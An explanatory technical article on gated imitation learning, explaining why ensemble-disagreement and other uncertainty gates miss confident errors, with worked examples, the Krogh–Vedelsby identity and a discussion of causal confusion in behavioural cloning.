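# Confident errors that never trigger a takeover request in gated imitation learning

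## How a learner decides to ask for a takeover, and how it can be wrong without asking

Imitation learning builds a controller, for a robot arm or a car, from examples of an expert performing the task. A recorder stores each observation with the action the expert took, and an algorithm fits a policy (a function from observations to actions) to those pairs. In gated imitation learning, the resulting policy, called the learner, acts by itself most of the time. A rule called the gate returns control to the expert when a number computed by the machine exceeds a threshold. The expert therefore doesn't have to watch, but if the learner is wrong while the number stays low, nobody steps in. These confident errors are dangerous because they trigger no takeover request, and they are hard to study because they don't appear in the log of requests.

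### Drift, and DAgger's remedy

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning to train a policy to match the expert's actions as closely as possible on the recorded states. Those states are all ones the expert visited. A learner that makes a small error leaves the expert's path and reaches states where it has fewer examples, so it makes more errors and drifts further.

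Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound on the harm this can do. Let ε be the probability that the learner errs at a single step in the states the expert meets, and let T be the number of steps in a run. The learner's extra cost over the expert can then be as large as T²ε, roughly because there are T chances for a first mistake, and a first mistake can spoil up to T remaining steps. At five decisions a second, a one-minute run has T = 300. With ε = 0.001, a naive estimate is 0.3 mistakes per run, but the bound is 90. Some problems reach this bound.

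Their experiments show a milder, everyday version of the problem. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, training the cloned policy on more laps of expert driving did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and rarely included a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The learner often ended up pressed against an obstacle and had no example of how to get free.

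DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), Ross and colleagues' method, collects examples from the states the learner actually visits. It trains a first policy on the demonstrations and runs it, and the expert labels every state the run visits with the action it would have taken there. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as asking "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, what the right action was. The algorithm adds these labels to the old data, retrains on everything, and repeats. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than T², provided that some policy the learner can represent imitates the expert well on the pooled data and that an expert could recover from a single wrong action at little extra cost. In the kart game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

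DAgger's expert labels every state, whether or not the learner is uncertain, so the labels correct confident errors as well as hesitant ones. With a gate, the expert no longer labels every state, so confident errors can go uncorrected.

### The human gate and the machine's gate

There are good reasons to give up DAgger when the expert is a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger puts a half-trained policy in charge of the vehicle while it gathers data. They also argue that people who supply steering commands without fully controlling the car get poor feedback from it, which makes their labels worse. Labelling a recording afterwards is no easier because, as Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) observe in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, the person cannot tell whether a correction was the right size.

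In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the human expert decides when to take over. The expert watches the car, takes the wheel when it seems to have entered an unsafe region, drives it back to safety and then returns control. The algorithm adds only the expert's actions during these interventions to its training data. Kelly and colleagues write the expert's rule for intervening as a function of the full state of the world, and the learner's policy as a function of an observation of that state. The expert can therefore respond to something the learner cannot sense. Experts can miss danger too, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where the expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly. But a tired supervisor's lapses have different causes from the learner's mistakes, which come from its data and sensors.

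The price is constant attention, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, consider impractical when a few people supervise many robots. Hence robot-gated methods, where the machine applies a rule of the form

request a takeover if u(s) > τ

with s the current state, u the signal and τ the threshold. There are several families of signal:

- EnsembleDAgger uses ensemble disagreement, the variance of the actions that several separately trained copies of the policy propose.
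- SafeDAgger and, alongside an ensemble, ThriftyDAgger use a risk predictor, a model trained to estimate whether the learner will deviate from the expert or fail at the task.
- Diff-DAgger uses a generative policy's own loss: its policy produces actions by removing noise from random numbers, and the gate thresholds the denoising loss for the proposed action, as Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, describe it.
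- Other methods use distance from the training data, for instance to the nearest recorded state, though Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, report that such measures struggle when observations have many dimensions.

All of these are substitutes for measuring whether the action is wrong, which would require comparing it with the expert's action. The purpose of a gate is to avoid asking the expert for that action at every step.

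### Four outcomes

An error here is an action that the expert would find unacceptable, which takes judgement to determine. Cai and colleagues count a deviation when the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's exceeds a set tolerance. This is convenient, but Hoque and colleagues object that the same distance can be harmless when a gripper moves through free space and disastrous when it is closing on an object. Suppose the expert has judged the learner's actions in 1,000 visited states and found errors in 50. The gate makes 100 requests, 30 of them in states where the learner errs.

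| | Request (u > τ) | No request (u ≤ τ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner in error | 30 caught errors | 20 confident errors | 50 |
| Learner correct | 70 false alarms | 880 left alone, rightly | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, P(u ≤ τ | error), is the share of errors that produce no request, here 20/50, or 40%. False alarms make up 70/100, or 70%, of the requests. Among the states that produced no request, the error rate is 20/900, or about 2.2%.

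The gate misses two errors in five, yet an expert who answers its 100 requests finds that seven in ten were needless and may well conclude that it is too cautious. The 2.2% error rate among unflagged states is low mainly because errors were rare to begin with (5% of states), and 300 unflagged steps at that rate would still contain six or seven errors.

The request rate is the only one of these measures that anybody can read directly from the log, but gates with the same request rate can miss very different numbers of errors. The gate in this example has a request rate of 10%. With the same 100 requests, a perfect ranking of the same states would catch all 50 errors, for a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm share of 50%, and would leave no errors among the unflagged states. A gate that picked its 100 states at random would catch about 5 errors, for a miss rate of about 90% and a false-alarm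 share of about 95%, and the unflagged states would contain errors at the same 5% rate as before. In ThriftyDAgger, the request rate is not a finding, because the user chooses it, and Hoque and colleagues set each threshold so that the chosen share of previously visited states lies above it. A falling request rate means less work for the expert, but it does not show whether safety has improved. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, that withholding necessary assistance can undermine safety or task completion even as fewer interventions cut costs.

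Many robotics papers count whole runs instead of states. Li and colleagues, for example, report the share of failed runs in which the gate fires and the share of successful runs in which it does not, and average the two into a "balanced accuracy". The miss rate over runs is one minus the first share, so a balanced accuracy of 0.9 is compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 20%. When whole runs are counted, a gate that fires after the damage still counts as catching the failure, so Li and colleagues report the time of firing separately.

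### Errors below the threshold

Cai and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake from simulated driving with an ensemble-variance gate. In one, the car in front suddenly turns right and the human judges that a takeover is necessary, but the variance stays under the threshold. In the other, the variance crosses the threshold on a curve that the learner was handling well. Cai and colleagues took these examples from two trajectories they picked to motivate their own method, so the examples show that both mistakes happen but not how often.

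HG-DAgger gets closer to a measurement. Although a human does the gating there, Kelly and colleagues also record the ensemble's disagreement, which they call doubt, at each moment when the human takes over. They then define τ as the mean doubt over the last quarter of those takeovers. In simulation they started a trained policy from difficult positions near parked cars. Runs that started with doubt at or below τ had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre, and runs that started above it had about 7.5. For leaving the road the figures were 0.6 and 12.1. So the signal carries real information. It also leaves a remainder: the low-doubt runs still crashed sometimes. (How many of those crashes were confident errors one cannot say, because the sorting went by the starting position, and doubt may have risen above τ before the crash.)

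Because τ is a mean, some of the takeovers used to compute it must have happened at a doubt below τ, unless all the values were equal. A gate with that threshold would have made no request at the moment of those takeovers, though it might have made one a little earlier or later. Kelly and colleagues did not use τ as an automatic gate in these experiments; they leave that for future work.

A missed failure is recorded only if someone is watching. The FIRE system of Ablett and colleagues halts the robot after a certain number of consecutive suspicious steps and asks the human whether failure was really coming. If the human says no, the system raises that number by one. If the human has to stop the robot unprompted, the system lowers the number by three, because Ablett and colleagues consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm. If the human left and returned only on request, the system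 would still adjust for false alarms but never for misses, so every adjustment would make it less likely to halt the robot and ask.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

Designers of gates usually describe u as an estimate of uncertainty. The literature distinguishes two kinds, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) discusses at length. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in what the learner is trying to predict. If an expert passes a parked car on the left half the time and on the right half the time, at random, no number of demonstrations will let the learner predict which side the expert will choose next. Epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge, as when the learner has never seen a parked car. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual explanation that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulates, while more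 of the same data does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A gate should respond to epistemic uncertainty, because the expert's answer then teaches the learner something. It has less reason to respond when the expert varies between left and right, since both may be acceptable.

More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data is relevant. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-aleatoric uncertainty remains after any amount of data from the conditions in which the system runs, although a single observation obtained in another way would remove it. In the proof's example, the correct prediction depends on one hidden bit that ordinary operation gives no information about, so a robot in that position could run for years without learning it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers use "aleatoric"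 and "epistemic" for more concepts than two words can cover.

The larger gap is between the uncertainty a learner should have and u, the number used to estimate it. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in this field usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. This definition leaves out the possibility that every parameter setting that fits the data is wrong in the same way, for instance because the model never receives the input that matters. In that case, the learner can compute u correctly, get a low value, and still choose the wrong action.

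Calibration is another separate property. A probability forecast is calibrated if the event happens in 5% of the cases to which it assigns 5%, and likewise for other probabilities. A gate needs its signal to order states by how likely an error is, which calibration does not guarantee. In the example above, a model that assigned an error probability of 5% to each of the 1,000 states would be perfectly calibrated but useless as a gate, because it gives no reason to ask in one state rather than another. Ensemble variance is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated as it stands, but it might still order states well. Robotics papers often use "calibrate" to mean choosing τ, which is different.

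### Why a lower threshold may not help

The obvious response to a 40% miss rate is to lower τ and accept more requests. On a fixed set of states, lowering τ can never increase the number of misses. Whether the extra requests catch any of the 20 missed errors depends on where those errors rank by u among the 900 unflagged states.

If the 20 missed errors score just under the threshold, 20 more requests catch them all. If they are scattered at random among the states below it, doubling the requests from 100 to 200 catches about two more errors (100 × 20/900 ≈ 2.2) and adds some 98 false alarms, so the expert could have done as well by taking over at random. If they score lower than all the correct states, τ has to fall past all 880 remaining correct states before the gate catches a single one of them, and by then the expert is in control almost continuously and the gate has no function.

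The standard summary of an ordering is the ROC curve, which plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct cases flagged as τ varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Ablett and colleagues used these curves to compare their failure predictor with the disagreement among a ten-member ensemble on three simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 complete runs for each snapshot of the policy. Their predictor beat chance in most cases, but more training data did not consistently improve it, and neither signal was better in every case. Requesting help when either signal flagged a failure gave at least reasonable results overall, which suggests that the two do not miss exactly the same failures.

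Even a good area can mislead, because it averages over all errors. Thirty errors with very high scores will raise it substantially even if another twenty score about the same as the correct states or lower, and no setting of τ is useful for those twenty.

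## Why agreement within an ensemble does not show that it is right

A gate based on ensemble disagreement relies on separately trained copies of a policy extrapolating differently where the demonstrations don't constrain them. Trusting an action because the copies nearly agree on it assumes that the state is familiar and that the policy acts correctly in familiar states. The first assumption often holds, but the second is much weaker, and measuring disagreement does not test it.

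### EnsembleDAgger's two rules

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) build the learner from several neural networks and train each on the same pooled data to minimise the squared difference between its output and the expert's action. They used ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum and, to save time, five smaller ones for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Because the networks share their data and design, they differ only through randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The learner's action is the mean of the networks' outputs, and Menda and colleagues call the disagreement among those outputs "doubt".

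The learner acts in a state s only if two conditions hold:

D(s) ≤ χ and ‖ā(s) − a*(s)‖² ≤ δ

Here D is the disagreement, ā the mean action, a* the expert's action, and χ and δ are thresholds. The condition on D is the variance rule. The other condition, the deviation rule, compares the learner's action with the expert's. EnsembleDAgger can apply both rules during training because the expert labels every state. (*CubeDAgger* (2025), which takes EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, also describes an expert who supplies an action at every time step.) Once the expert has left, only the variance rule can run. A robot-gated system that thresholds ensemble variance therefore applies only one of EnsembleDAgger's two rules and does not check the learner's action against the expert's.

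Menda and colleagues expected the variance rule to matter more than the deviation rule, since a learner with low doubt should be close to its training data and hence to the expert. Their experiments give this some support. On the pendulum, they set each rule so that the learner would control the same share of the possible states. Under the variance rule, these states clustered around the labelled ones, while under the deviation rule they were scattered, and some were dangerous states where the learner's action merely happened to match the expert's. On HalfCheetah, the variance rule alone trained a better learner than the deviation rule alone when both reduced the joint score of learner and expert by the same amount.

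But they also concede that the variance rule allows an arbitrarily large deviation in a sufficiently familiar state, and so can still lead to unsafe states. The pendulum experiment could hardly have exposed this, because its expert used no information that the ten networks lacked. The expert is a fixed formula applied to the same two numbers that the learner receives, the angle and its rate of change.

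Menda and colleagues present the ensemble as an approximation to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a variance at every input, with the variance growing as the input moves away from the training points. They tested this directly on a wavy function of one variable with eight noise-free samples. They fitted a true Gaussian process, two kinds of ensemble and a single network with random units switched off, rescaled the spreads to the same total, and compared the curves by eye. The ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process. This is weak evidence that the approximation holds for a policy that takes camera images as input, and even a perfect match would not show that the action the ensemble agrees on is right. For fixed settings, the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the expert's actions there. Reversing the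 sign of every steering command in the demonstrations would leave the variance unchanged.

### The error that cancels out of the signal

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give the exact relation between disagreement and error. For M members with outputs a₁ to a_M, equally weighted:

(ā − a*)² = (1/M) Σ (aᵢ − a*)² − (1/M) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. This follows from writing each member's error as (aᵢ − ā) + (ā − a*), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The identity holds at every input, however the members were produced.

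The left side cannot be negative, so disagreement can never exceed the members' average squared error. High disagreement therefore means that the members' average error is high, although their mean prediction may still be accurate. Low disagreement does not show that the error is small. Krogh and Vedelsby make this point, and add that the members of a strongly biased ensemble agree even outside the training set because they compute very similar functions.

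Take a steering command whose correct value is 0, and two ensembles of five:

| Members' outputs | Mean | Error of the mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | about 0.006 |
| −0.20, −0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | about 0.14 |

In the top row, the average squared member error is 0.09004 and the disagreement is 0.00004. Subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.09, so the ensemble mean is off by 0.30, nearly fifty times the standard deviation. If the correct steering had been 0.30, the members could have produced the same five outputs, with the same standard deviation, and their mean would have had no error. In the bottom row, the members disagree far more, but their mean is exactly right. Any threshold low enough to trigger a takeover request for the top row would also trigger one for the bottom row.

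A simple model shows how general this is. Suppose every member's error is a shared part b plus an individual part with mean zero and variance σ², and that the individual parts of any two members have correlation ρ. Then

expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)

(The second line divides the squared deviations by M − 1. Dividing by M instead, as the identity does, multiplies the result by (M − 1)/M, or 0.8 for five members.) The signal does not depend on the shared error b. Adding members does not help either, because it shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/M term, so the error approaches b² + ρσ² as M grows.

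As the members' errors become more correlated, the ensemble's expected squared error rises, while the disagreement that should warn of it falls. With b = 0, σ = 0.1 and five members, uncorrelated errors give an expected squared error of 0.002 and a disagreement of 0.01. Raising ρ to 0.9 increases the expected squared error more than fourfold, to 0.0092, and reduces the disagreement to a tenth of its previous value, 0.001.

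*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same formula for panels of AI judges that score another model's answers. It concludes that detecting an error shared by all the judges requires an outside reference or further assumptions, in addition to the judges' scores and disagreement. In gated imitation learning, the outside reference is the expert's action, which the deviation rule uses but the variance rule does not.

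Variance gates may still work in practice. The shared error b and the ensemble variance σ²(1 − ρ) both differ from state to state. If they tend to be large in the same states, the gate will request takeovers in roughly the right places even though it does not measure b. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens, and the answer depends on what produced the shared error.

### Where shared error comes from

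The most obvious source of shared error is the training data. If the recorder pairs every steering command with a camera frame from a fraction of a second later, all members learn to steer late and agree with each other. If the expert has changed what counts as the right action since the data was recorded, all members reproduce the old action.

Members also share a design. A policy that receives small grey images cannot use colour, whatever its initial random weights, and members that start from the same pretrained image network inherit its insensitivity to certain features. Training also favours cues that are easy to learn. If such a cue accompanied the expert's actions without causing them, training pushes every member towards it. The next section covers this problem, called causal confusion. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*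 (Lee and Har, 2026) cites studies in which robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction sometimes ignored the instruction and repeated memorised movements.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes the same outcome outside robotics, in neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations. It warns that when ensemble members converge to highly correlated solutions, their uncertainty estimates are narrow even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

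### How often members agree on a wrong answer

Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, where the right answer is known and training many copies takes little compute. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied how much networks differ when they are trained from different random starting points. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of those classes. They measured the difference between the predicted probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Independent runs gave 0.384, while methods that need less compute, such as taking snapshots from one training run or sampling weights around one solution, gave between 0.034 and 0.155. Random starting points therefore produce real variety, and more of it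 than the alternatives do.

Fort and colleagues also calculated how often two classifiers would disagree if their errors were unrelated. If each were right 90% of the time, they would give different labels on about 19% of the images and the same wrong label on only about 0.1%. If they made exactly the same errors, those figures would be 0% and 10%. Fort and colleagues found that independently initialized networks disagree less than they would if their errors were unrelated.

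*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on gating. The study tested ten five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, using familiar test images and images from shifted or corrupted versions of each collection. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar images, consistent with the usual account. But among images for which the individual networks' predictions were equally uncertain, the expected disagreement was nearly identical for familiar and unfamiliar images. Any remaining difference was a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

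When the networks in an ensemble are each confident about an unfamiliar image, they disagree about it, on average, no more than about a familiar image on which they are equally confident. Yet their confidence is less reliable on unfamiliar images. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, and found a gap of 0.7 percentage points on ordinary test images and 20.6 points on heavily corrupted ones, where accuracy dropped from 95% to about 58%. The measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but overconfidence is much more likely given such a large drop in accuracy. The ensemble was still the best calibrated of the four methods compared, so these results are not a reason to prefer a single network.

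Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of nearly the same overall performance. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. By the identity above, which they use in its form for class probabilities, disagreement equals the improvement from averaging. They conclude that disagreement estimates how much a larger model would improve. If so, disagreement is unlikely to reveal an error that a larger model trained on the same data would also make.

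This finding does not fully carry over to robots. The classifiers output a probability for each class, but EnsembleDAgger's networks output only an action, so researchers cannot hold each network's uncertainty constant in the same way. The finding also concerns averages over images, so disagreement may still identify some particular errors well.

The most useful measure to have would be average wrong agreement, which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines as the fraction of comparisons, across every pair of members and every test input, in which both members give the same wrong answer. Five members make ten pairs, so three inputs give thirty comparisons, and twelve shared wrong answers give 0.4. A robotics version would need one tolerance for when two actions count as the same and another for when an action counts as wrong, but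 an evaluator with the expert's labels could compute it from any ensemble's outputs.

Recent comparisons of large models offer some evidence on whether a more varied ensemble would do better. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The paper estimates that the 17 models amount to fewer than three independent voters. Part of that correlation may only mean that some questions are hard for every model, and two models can both be wrong but give different answers.

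*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The same figures do give some support for gating on disagreement, though. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so all of them were wrong on only 1.6%. The majority was wrong on 15.7%. In about nine out of ten majority errors, then, at least one model gave the right answer and so disagreed with the majority. A gate that requested help whenever a single model disagreed would have caught those errors. It might also have requested help on a great many questions that the majority got right, but the published figures do not show how many.

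### Unfamiliar states that disagreement does catch

Ensemble disagreement is a popular signal for good reason. In Krogh and Vedelsby's active-learning experiment, five networks learned a square wave one example at a time. Choosing the example on which the networks disagreed most, from 800 random candidates, gave clearly lower error than choosing at random. Kelly and colleagues' collision rates in HG-DAgger also suggest that disagreement is useful.

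A medical example shows why Abe and colleagues' findings should not be read too simply. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three copies of a network that outlines brain tumours on scans, trained from different random seeds. When the scans were artificially corrupted, disagreement among the copies rose, giving a warning that a single network's stated confidence did not. However, the useful signal was the relative rise, and the disagreement remained small in absolute terms. Disagreement that small can easily stay below a gate's fixed threshold, even after rising.

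Lee and Har tested whether disagreement predicts failure on simulated robot arms. They made four copies of one large policy, each with small random changes to its weights, instead of training several policies. They then measured how much the copies' actions differed from one another and from the original's. Each test consisted of 500 runs over ten tasks, with the objects moved from their usual places. On tasks about spatial arrangement, this disagreement separated failed from successful runs very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.961. On tasks about handling different objects, where the policy failed in 79% of runs, the area was only 0.640. Drawing several actions at random from the unchanged policy gave areas of 0.943 and 0.484 on the same two tests, and 0.484 is slightly worse than chance.

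A score can be excellent when objects are displaced in one way and poor when they are displaced in another, so a single reported area under the curve is weak evidence that a gate will work in other conditions. Separately trained policies might have done better on the harder test, since Fort and colleagues found little variety among networks sampled close to one solution.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, found a close link between ensemble disagreement and success. Its analysis of the standard evaluation on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten such tasks, found that the evaluation mainly tests whether a score can tell well-demonstrated tasks from poorly demonstrated ones. Random variation between runs obscured the ranking of situations within a task. A gate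 has to distinguish between those situations moment by moment, in a task the robot has usually practised.

### Low disagreement off the track

In a September 2026 study of simulated driving, disagreement within an ensemble failed to rise even when the car was plainly in trouble. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, trained an ensemble of five policies by behavioural cloning on recordings of an expert in a racing game. They then let a separate learner, also cloned from the expert, practise on its own with no takeover gate, using a reward based on the ensemble's uncertainty score. At every step the learner received +1 if the score was at or below the 98th percentile of scores on the expert's own data, and −1 if it was above.

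The ensemble members always had Gaussian action distributions. The learner had either a Gaussian distribution, which can produce steering commands outside the permitted range that the system then clips, or a Beta distribution, which cannot exceed that range. With the Gaussian learner, the score occasionally crossed the threshold. With the Beta learner, it often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or had left the track, so the reward remained at +1 for most steps. A gate using the same score and threshold would not have requested a takeover in those states.

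It is harder to tell how much of this is shared error. Petrazzini and Antonelo calculated the score by multiplying the ensemble's covariance matrix on both sides by the learner's action, aᵀΣa, instead of using the plain variance of the members' actions. Halving a command therefore cuts its score to a quarter, and a gentle command can score low even where the five members differ widely. Some of the missing warnings may come from this formula rather than from shared error, and a gate on the plain variance might have fired in some of the same states. They published plots of the signal for only the first 1,000 steps and trained each configuration only once, so their results don't give a miss rate.

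In one comparison, the Beta learner's average score was 794 at the start of practice and 267 at the end. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the decline in the Beta learners to a nearly constant reward, which gives the algorithm little basis for distinguishing good actions from bad. But the Gaussian learner, trained on the same demonstrations with a reward that did sometimes change, rose to 720 and then fell to 240, so something besides the nearly constant reward must have contributed.

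### What more diversity buys

Bootstrapping trains each member on its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so members differ more where data is sparse. Bootstrapping raises the individual part of the error but does not change b, because every resample comes from the same expert and contains the same misleading cues. The effect is even weaker when resampling individual frames of a recording, since a dropped frame usually has a near-duplicate next to it. Petrazzini and Antonelo bootstrapped their five driving policies, but this did not prevent the low scores off the track. Fort and colleagues note earlier findings that bootstrapping can even make predictions worse, for instance in small ensembles.

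Different architectures can do more, at least in principle. If each member i has its own systematic error bᵢ, the differences among these errors contribute to the disagreement, and only the part common to all members stays invisible. In the steering example, if one of the five members has a different design that doesn't share the bias, it might output 0 while the others output 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. The mean improves only from 0.30 to 0.24, which is still badly wrong, but the standard deviation rises from about 0.006 to 0.12, making the error much easier to detect.

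Abe and colleagues tested mixed ensembles by drawing four networks at a time, of similar accuracy but possibly different architectures, from collections of 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. The mixed ensembles were no more accurate on shifted images than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted. This result concerns the average prediction, so it leaves open whether the spread within a mixed ensemble flags more of the errors. *Hidden Clones* suggests a modest gain at best, since the correlation across families was still 0.53. Training a new architecture on the old demonstrations also gives no protection against flaws in them.

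Ordinary training does not force the members of an ensemble to differ in unfamiliar states, and Keller and colleagues observe that in practice they often converge to similar functions. Explicit priors over functions address this weakness. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes one such method, anchored ensembling, which pulls each member during training towards its own random draw from a prior, so that the members keep different assumptions where training data are lacking. Researchers dispute whether ordinary ensembles already amount to Bayesian inference, and *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that they do, exactly. Abe and colleagues found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike their ensembles, gives more variance on unfamiliar inputs after one controls for the other source of uncertainty. So a better prior can plausibly reduce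 the number of unfamiliar states in which all members agree.

Keller and colleagues dispense with the second policy altogether. They take the internal representation that a single trained robot policy computes for each observation, store it for observations from the demonstrations, and use a Gaussian process to calculate how well those stored points cover a new one. With z for the new representation, Z for the stored ones and k for a function that measures similarity, the score is

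u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

where K holds the similarities among the stored points and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 far from all demonstrations and close to 0 near them. On LIBERO-10 it performed about as well as disagreement between two policies and took up to about fifty times less computing time. Under deliberate changes to the camera image, the instruction or the robot's state, it detected most changes at least as sensitively as the ensemble.

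This works only if the policy's representation separates unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, which Keller and colleagues assume but do not enforce. The formula also includes neither the expert's actions nor the learner's, because it was designed to measure coverage of the demonstrations. The score is therefore low in a state that closely resembles the demonstrations, even if the policy has learned to respond to the wrong feature of the scene.

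## Learning the wrong cue from correct demonstrations

A recording shows what an expert did in each state, but not which part of the scene the expert was responding to. If another part changed along with the true cause, a learner can predict the recorded actions from that part instead, a problem called causal confusion.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two driving policies learn from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both policies fit the recordings closely, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

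This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the light is on in every braking frame except perhaps the first. On the road, however, the light depends on the learner's own braking. The learner doesn't brake while the light is off, so the light stays off, whatever is in front of the car.

An extra input like this does little harm in ordinary supervised learning, where the test data come from the same source as the training data, so the light still accompanies braking. In imitation learning, the learner's actions produce its next observations, so the link between the light and the pedestrian disappears once the learner drives. A policy trained without the light cannot depend on that link, so it can perform better despite having less input.

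De Haan and colleagues describe this problem in terms of interventions. The expert's action A depends on some of the observed variables X₁ to Xₙ, the causes. The rest are nuisance variables, which correlate with A because the previous state and action influence them too. Behavioural cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action given the recorded values of the variables. The learner needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of that action if somebody set those values by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make the expert brake. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that gets all these interventional probabilities right must also have the right set of causes.

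Statistics computed from the recordings may not reveal which variables the expert used. In MountainCar, a simple simulated control task, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the two variables that the expert used. The previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A standard test measures how much information each variable adds about the next action once the previous state and action are known. All three variables dropped below 0.03 bits because the previous state and action fully determine the new state in the simulator, so the test would have identified none of them as a cause.

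### Better prediction, worse control

De Haan and colleagues' main experiments also added the previous action to the learner's input. They used MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown). In one version of each task, the learner received the previous action as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the image had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

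All the policies reached near-zero error on demonstrations held out from training. Without the previous action as an input, their reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but policies given that input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action played worse even though its held-out loss was lower.

This can also happen without a planted cue. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. The policy with this history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it needed more interventions on average (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures varied widely (±5.7 and ±2.6), so they are weak evidence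 on their own, but two earlier driving studies had also found that including history made performance worse.

### Repeating the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain why policies that see past observations so often learn the wrong cue. An expert's successive actions tend to be alike, and a learner that sees the last few observations can work out the previous action. It can then easily achieve a low error by predicting that the expert will repeat that action. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. For example, a driver waiting at a red light keeps braking and eventually accelerates. A policy that copies the previous action gets every frame right except the one in which the driver sets off, so when the policy itself is driving, it keeps braking and never sets off.

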